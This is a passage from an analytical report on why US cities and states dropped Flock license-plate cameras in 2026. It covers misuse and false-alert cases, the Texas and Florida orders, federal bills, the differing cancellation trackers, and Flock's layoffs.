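Some cancellations also led to others. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced in October that the city would let its contract expire in July 2027, partly because the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Police in Menasha, Wisconsin, lost trust in Flock because of how it had treated other towns. Five agencies around Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, left Flock together in September after learning that their data had gone out of state.

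Vandalism and theft contributed to cancellations in a few places. The sheriff of St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew after someone stole half of the county's cameras.

### Stalking charges and wrongful stops

In Lufkin, Texas, a police officer faces 100 counts of misusing public information for allegedly using Flock cameras to follow 11 people for more than a year. The Texas Tribune reported in late August that at least six Texas police departments and sheriff's offices had announced in a single month that officers had been suspended, investigated or charged. Many of the cases in the Washington Post's nationwide count involved partners or relatives.

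Such cases led directly to some cancellations. Chandler, Arizona, dropped its contract after an audit revealed misuse, and the sheriff of St. Charles County, Missouri, stopped using the cameras over an "abnormal pattern of searches." Chesterton, Indiana, appointed a special prosecutor to investigate a former police corporal before its council voted unanimously to drop Flock.

False alerts were another complaint. An alert can be false because the software misread a plate or because a hotlist still includes a stolen car that police have returned to its owner. If officers don't check the alert, they may treat an innocent driver as an armed car thief. The Institute for Justice reported in July that plate-reader errors had led police to stop dozens of innocent motorists, some of whom they held at gunpoint or jailed. Cumberland, Rhode Island, voted 6–1 to end its contract after a driver sued over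 a false arrest. Police in Farmington, Arkansas, recommended canceling after a false alert and complaints that cameras pointed at private property.

These objections could win over people who did not object to immigration enforcement, because any driver could be stalked by an officer or harmed by a misread plate. *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate* (2026), a Congressional Research Service overview for members of Congress, attributes the heightened scrutiny of plate readers to reports of misuse.

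### Texas stops paying for Flock cameras

On August 27, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered state agencies to pause funding for Flock cameras. His spokesman, Andrew Mahaleris, confirmed the order the next day in a statement to The Texas Tribune, which was about to publish an investigation of the spending. Mahaleris said agencies were "clarifying that those funds cannot be used for Flock cameras." He did not mention other brands, and the order did not stop anyone from using cameras they already had.

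A 2023 law added a $1 annual fee to Texas car insurance policies to combat catalytic converter theft. The fee has raised an estimated $81 million, according to The Texas Tribune. The Motor Vehicle Crime Prevention Authority, a small state agency, spent at least $30 million of it to help police install at least 3,200 Flock cameras. Lawmakers told the Tribune that nobody had discussed using the money for such cameras before the law passed.

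Mahaleris said most of the money that cities receive for the cameras comes from the federal government. DeFlock estimates that Texas has at least 13,000 Flock cameras, so the state grants helped pay for about a quarter of them. This gives his claim some support, but it does not show who paid for the rest.

Dallas police said they would cancel 321 state-funded cameras on September 15 to comply with the order, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dallas shuts down hundreds of Flock cameras after Abbott pauses funding* (2026). But they were already under local pressure. KWBU's *Dallas Police Department to stop using more than 300 of its Flock* (2026) reports that they made the announcement a day before the city council was due to consider a budget amendment to cancel Flock's funding.

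El Paso shut down all 150 of its cameras, which had depended on the grants. The city council also barred officials from installing more without council approval. Police in Killeen put off a decision on 76 grant-funded cameras while they waited for state guidance.

The Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police, paused new installations but kept using its existing network of at least 940 cameras. The Texas Tribune reviewed about 615,000 searches of that network from June 2026 and found that 48 percent came from outside Texas. In 111 searches, officers mentioned HSI, CBP or another immigration-related detail in their stated reason, such as "ICE deportation warrant."

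Those 111 entries are less than 0.02 percent of the total, though there may be others among the entries with vague reasons. Houston police ran 13 percent of all searches, more than any other agency. They had also run the most immigration searches of any Texas agency in Danville's 2025 audit.

The Department of Public Safety told the Tribune in July that only agencies with signed agreements could access its data. It had agreements with 206 agencies, but 3,075 had searched the network in June. After the newspaper asked about the difference, the department said the agencies without agreements had only been able to look up complete plate numbers, and that it would end that access too. The change should keep out most distant police departments, but officers at the 206 agencies with agreements can still search on ICE's behalf.

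Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent in the November election, had released an advertisement that week blaming him for the cameras. After the order, she accused him of pretending to "pump the brakes right before an election", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Abbott pauses state funding as Texas cities ditch Flock cameras*. The timing is somewhat suspicious, because Abbott acted just after her advertisement and the Tribune's questions. But Texas cities and counties had been canceling their Flock contracts for weeks, and Abbott cited the Lufkin case.

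### Florida clears its state highways

Florida went further on August 31, ordering police to remove plate readers of every brand from beside state highways. State law, as posted on the Florida Senate's website, lets police agencies install them there only "at the discretion of the Department of Transportation." The department used that discretion to revoke all existing permits.

Will Watts, the department's chief operating officer, signed the order as Engineering and Operations Memorandum 26-01. He cited an "exponential increase" in the cameras and "concerning reports of misuse, data privacy concerns, and surveillance schemes," The Apopka Chief reported. Police had 30 days to remove the devices, after which the department would remove them itself. The department also said it would not approve any more requests, according to The Capitolist's *FDOT Revokes Permits for License Plate Readers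 on State Highways* (2026).

The order left most of Florida's plate readers in place. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican who had called use of the technology "out of control", acknowledged that 98 percent of the readers were on local roads and private property. 352today (2026) reported that the order affected around 700 readers. If both numbers were right, Florida would have had about 35,000 plate readers, well over twice DeFlock's estimate for Texas, so one of the two Florida figures may be wrong.

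Some sheriffs did more than the order required. Sheriff T.K. Waters ended all use of plate readers in Duval County the same day, according to the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office's *JSO Discontinues Use of License Plate Readers* (2026). The Okaloosa County Sheriff's Office also began removing its cameras and suspending its program. The Tampa Police Department (2026) agreed to take down the 17 cameras on state roads but said plate readers had helped solve homicides and robberies.

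The Levy County sheriff complied but stressed that he had never used Flock. He had chosen another supplier after checking how it stored data, and he credited its cameras with catching a murder suspect. Cameras beside state roads had to be removed regardless of who supplied them.

Watts did not cite immigration searches as a reason for his order, and the order did not limit them. It covered where police could put cameras, not which databases they could search, so officers of Florida's wildlife agency, for example, could still search cameras in other states for ICE.

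The order may also be temporary. A future governor could let the department issue permits again, as WLRN's *FDOT revokes permits for Flock cameras installed on state land* (2026) notes. DeSantis said a lasting solution would have to come from the legislature.

### The Ban Flock Act and its rivals

In May, Representatives Scott Perry, a Republican, and Chuy García, a Democrat, proposed federal limits on plate readers. Their amendment to a highway bill would have banned the readers for everything except tolls. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and more than 40 other groups supported it.

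Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, proposed a narrower rule in July. It would require federal law enforcement agencies to get a warrant before accessing or searching data from state and local surveillance systems, according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces the PRIVACY Act* (2026).

Republican Representatives Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison wanted to cut off federal money for AI plate readers and the databases connected to them. Their bill, H.R. 10221, would exempt toll cameras and cameras within a mile of the northern or southern border that detect unlawful entry or smuggling. Burlison's office lists the progressive Democrat Ro Khanna and the conservative Republicans Chip Roy and Lauren Boebert as cosponsors.

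Two more bills appeared within three days of each other. On September 30, Senator Josh Hawley, who had begun investigating Flock that summer, introduced the Stop Flock Abuse Act, which would add safeguards for AI cameras. On October 2, Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Ban Flock Act. As Smalley (2026), in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*, explains, it would do three things:

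- bar the federal government from using plate readers
- withhold federal funding from states that deploy them
- let people sue the federal government if its use of plate readers violates their rights

Despite its name, the Ban Flock Act would let a state keep its Flock cameras if it gave up the federal money. *AOC, Sanders, Merkley roll out bill to ban Flock cameras* (Rowe, 2026) describes the provision that matters most for immigration searches, which would bar federal agencies from operating cameras or accessing plate-reader data. On that description, ICE could neither run its own searches nor use the results of a local officer's search.

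Self's warrant rule might also cover searches that local officers run at ICE's request, depending on how courts interpret "accessing" the data. Massie and Burlison's bill would affect immigration searches only indirectly, by making cameras more expensive for local police.

None of these proposals appears to have become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

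### Why the trackers disagree

Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, California, counted 90 places that ended Flock contracts in August, about four times as many as in July. By the end of the month, it had counted 214 since 2021, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Other trackers have different totals, mainly because they use different rules and dates.

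| Tracker | What it counts | Starts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Justice | Flock contracts and agreements that cities, counties, sheriffs and institutions ended, suspended or did not renew | 2021 | 214 by late August 2026 |
| Institute for Justice | Local governments that ended or did not renew a contract with any plate-reader company; leaves out pauses and changes of supplier | January 2025 | 284 by October 22, 2026 |
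| DeFlock | Agencies and local governments that canceled, suspended or rejected a contract, or switched off cameras | January 2026 | More than 50 by mid-August 2026 |

The suspension in Los Angeles fits Secure Justice's rules but not the Institute for Justice's. NPR's February count also included suspensions.

The two largest trackers mostly agree over the same period. Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, counted 165 exits in nearly eight months of 2026. The Institute for Justice counted 144 from January to August, and the gap is about what one would expect if Secure Justice also included some suspensions. For August alone, the totals are 90 and 86. Both trackers probably rely on the same local news reports, so they could agree and still miss the same unreported exits.

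DeFlock's total was only "more than 50" by mid-August, even though its rules are broader than the Institute for Justice's and the institute's list already had 58 exits from January to July. DeFlock may have been slower to record exits.

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker*, a community-maintained spreadsheet, lists the approximate date of a vote, announcement or news report rather than the day the cameras were turned off. A city can therefore appear there months before its contract ends.

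The Institute for Justice's list has 284 entries but includes Newburgh, New York, and Newport, Kentucky, twice each, so it covers 282 places. A few of these places only partly ended their use of the cameras. Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, for example, voted to remove cameras from its parks. The list also includes towns that canceled before Flock installed any cameras.

Every tracker counts a place as one exit regardless of its number of cameras, so El Paso, with 150, counts the same as a village with two or three. Even 282 local governments would be less than 5 percent of the 6,000 communities Flock claimed in July.

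### Flock's ten-to-one claim

Flock spokesperson Courtney Terlecki said in August that new city partnerships in 2026 had outpaced nonrenewals "by approximately 10 to one." The company did not say how many new customers it had, so outsiders cannot check the ratio directly.

If Terlecki used "nonrenewals" to mean every departure, the 144 exits counted by the Institute for Justice through the end of August would imply about 1,440 new cities in eight months. That is hard to reconcile with Flock's own totals, which rose from more than 5,000 communities in May 2025 to more than 6,000 in July 2026.

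But the institute labels only 34 of those 144 exits as nonrenewals or decisions to cut funding. Most of the rest were early terminations. Ten new cities for each of the 34 would be 340, which fits Flock's growth much better. Terlecki's claim could therefore be true if it counts only cities that let their contracts lapse, but that would exclude most of the cities that left.

Even an accurate ratio would be little help in predicting the future, because most of the year's cancellations came in August or later. Terlecki's figure also covers new partnerships rather than cameras or revenue, so it cannot show whether the network's coverage grew.

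### The reasons cities gave

The Institute for Justice describes each exit, usually in one sentence. The table sorts all 284 entries by the main reason given in its description.

| Period | All exits | Immigration or federal access | Privacy, trust or public opposition | Misuse or false alerts | Cost or usefulness | State order | No clear reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
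| January–March 2026 | 16 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| April–June 2026 | 20 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| July 2026 | 22 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| August 2026 | 86 | 0 | 50 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 21 |
| September 2026 | 89 | 1 | 48 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 23 |
| October 1–22, 2026 | 30 | 0 | 14 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 284 | 6 | 149 | 14 | 25 | 11 | 79 |

Immigration or federal access is the main reason for leaving in only six descriptions. Five of those exits came before July, when the list was still short. The sixth was in Newburgh, where residents and council members worried about federal agents gathering data. It was the only one of the 227 exits from July to October with that main reason.

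The true number of exits over immigration is certainly higher. The entries for Oak Park and Evanston mention only a state investigation into data sharing, although federal access was central to Evanston's decision. The entry for Columbia Heights, Minnesota, cites only "pushback from residents", although ICE's possible access was a primary concern there. The institute is also suing over warrantless searches, so its staff may be quicker to notice a privacy argument than an immigration one.

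Some officials raised the same problem as Santa Cruz, a lack of control over their data, without mentioning ICE. The council in Hutto, Texas, left Flock because the city's policies did not bind the outside agencies that could search its data. The table lists this as a privacy concern, but the same lack of control allowed immigration searches of data from cities that opposed them.

The count in the state-order column is also too low, because El Paso's entry gives no reason, although the city blamed the loss of state funding. Of the 11 exits in that column, eight were in Florida and three in Texas. The orders in those two states still cannot have started the surge, because both came in the last five days of August.

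Cost became a more common reason in July, when it accounted for six of the 22 exits. Misuse first appeared as a main reason that month, in Nelson, Georgia. Both remained far less common than general concerns about privacy and trust, which account for almost three-quarters of the entries with a clear reason. But reports of misuse may have caused much of that distrust, so the misuse column probably understates their influence.

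In the table, immigration is an important stated reason for several early exits, but few of the governments that left in late summer publicly gave it as their main one. The immigration disclosures may still have helped cause those later exits indirectly, because they led residents to form local groups and request search logs, which can also expose stalking and unwanted sharing. The table lists only stated reasons, so it cannot show how many cities would have left without those groups and requests.

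Exits fell from about three a day in September to 1.4 a day in the first 22 days of October. The surge may have been ending, or the institute may not yet have found all of October's exits.

### Job cuts in October and December

*Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reported that voluntary departures in October had reduced Flock's workforce of around 1,600 by 18 percent. On December 2, the company announced that it would lay off another 28 percent.

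A notice to Georgia labor officials listed 391 job losses among Flock's 1,409 employees, ABC News reported. An 18 percent cut from 1,600 would have left fewer employees, about 1,310, so the 1,600 figure may have been rough, or some people who had agreed to leave may still have been on the payroll. By the notice's figures, Flock would have 1,018 employees left, roughly a third fewer than before October.

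Cofounders Garrett Langley and Paige Todd told the remaining employees that the past year had been "the most challenging we've faced." They wrote that some problems affected the whole industry and others only Flock, but did not name them. They also said crime victims thank the company every day (Gibbs, 2026, *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash*).

Flock said it laid off staff to control costs after its growth slowed in 2026 (DiRienzo, 2026, *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech*). It had already cut spending on software, travel and events. It did not specifically blame misuse of the cameras or the cities that had left.

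Slower growth is compatible with Terlecki's claim that Flock was still gaining more cities than it lost. But investors had valued the company at $8.4 billion in April, before most of the cancellations, and it probably hired for much faster expansion. The backlash could have hurt sales in cities that never had a contract, and those lost sales do not appear in any tracker's total. Flock has not published how much revenue it lost from departing customers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the slowdown came from cancellations.
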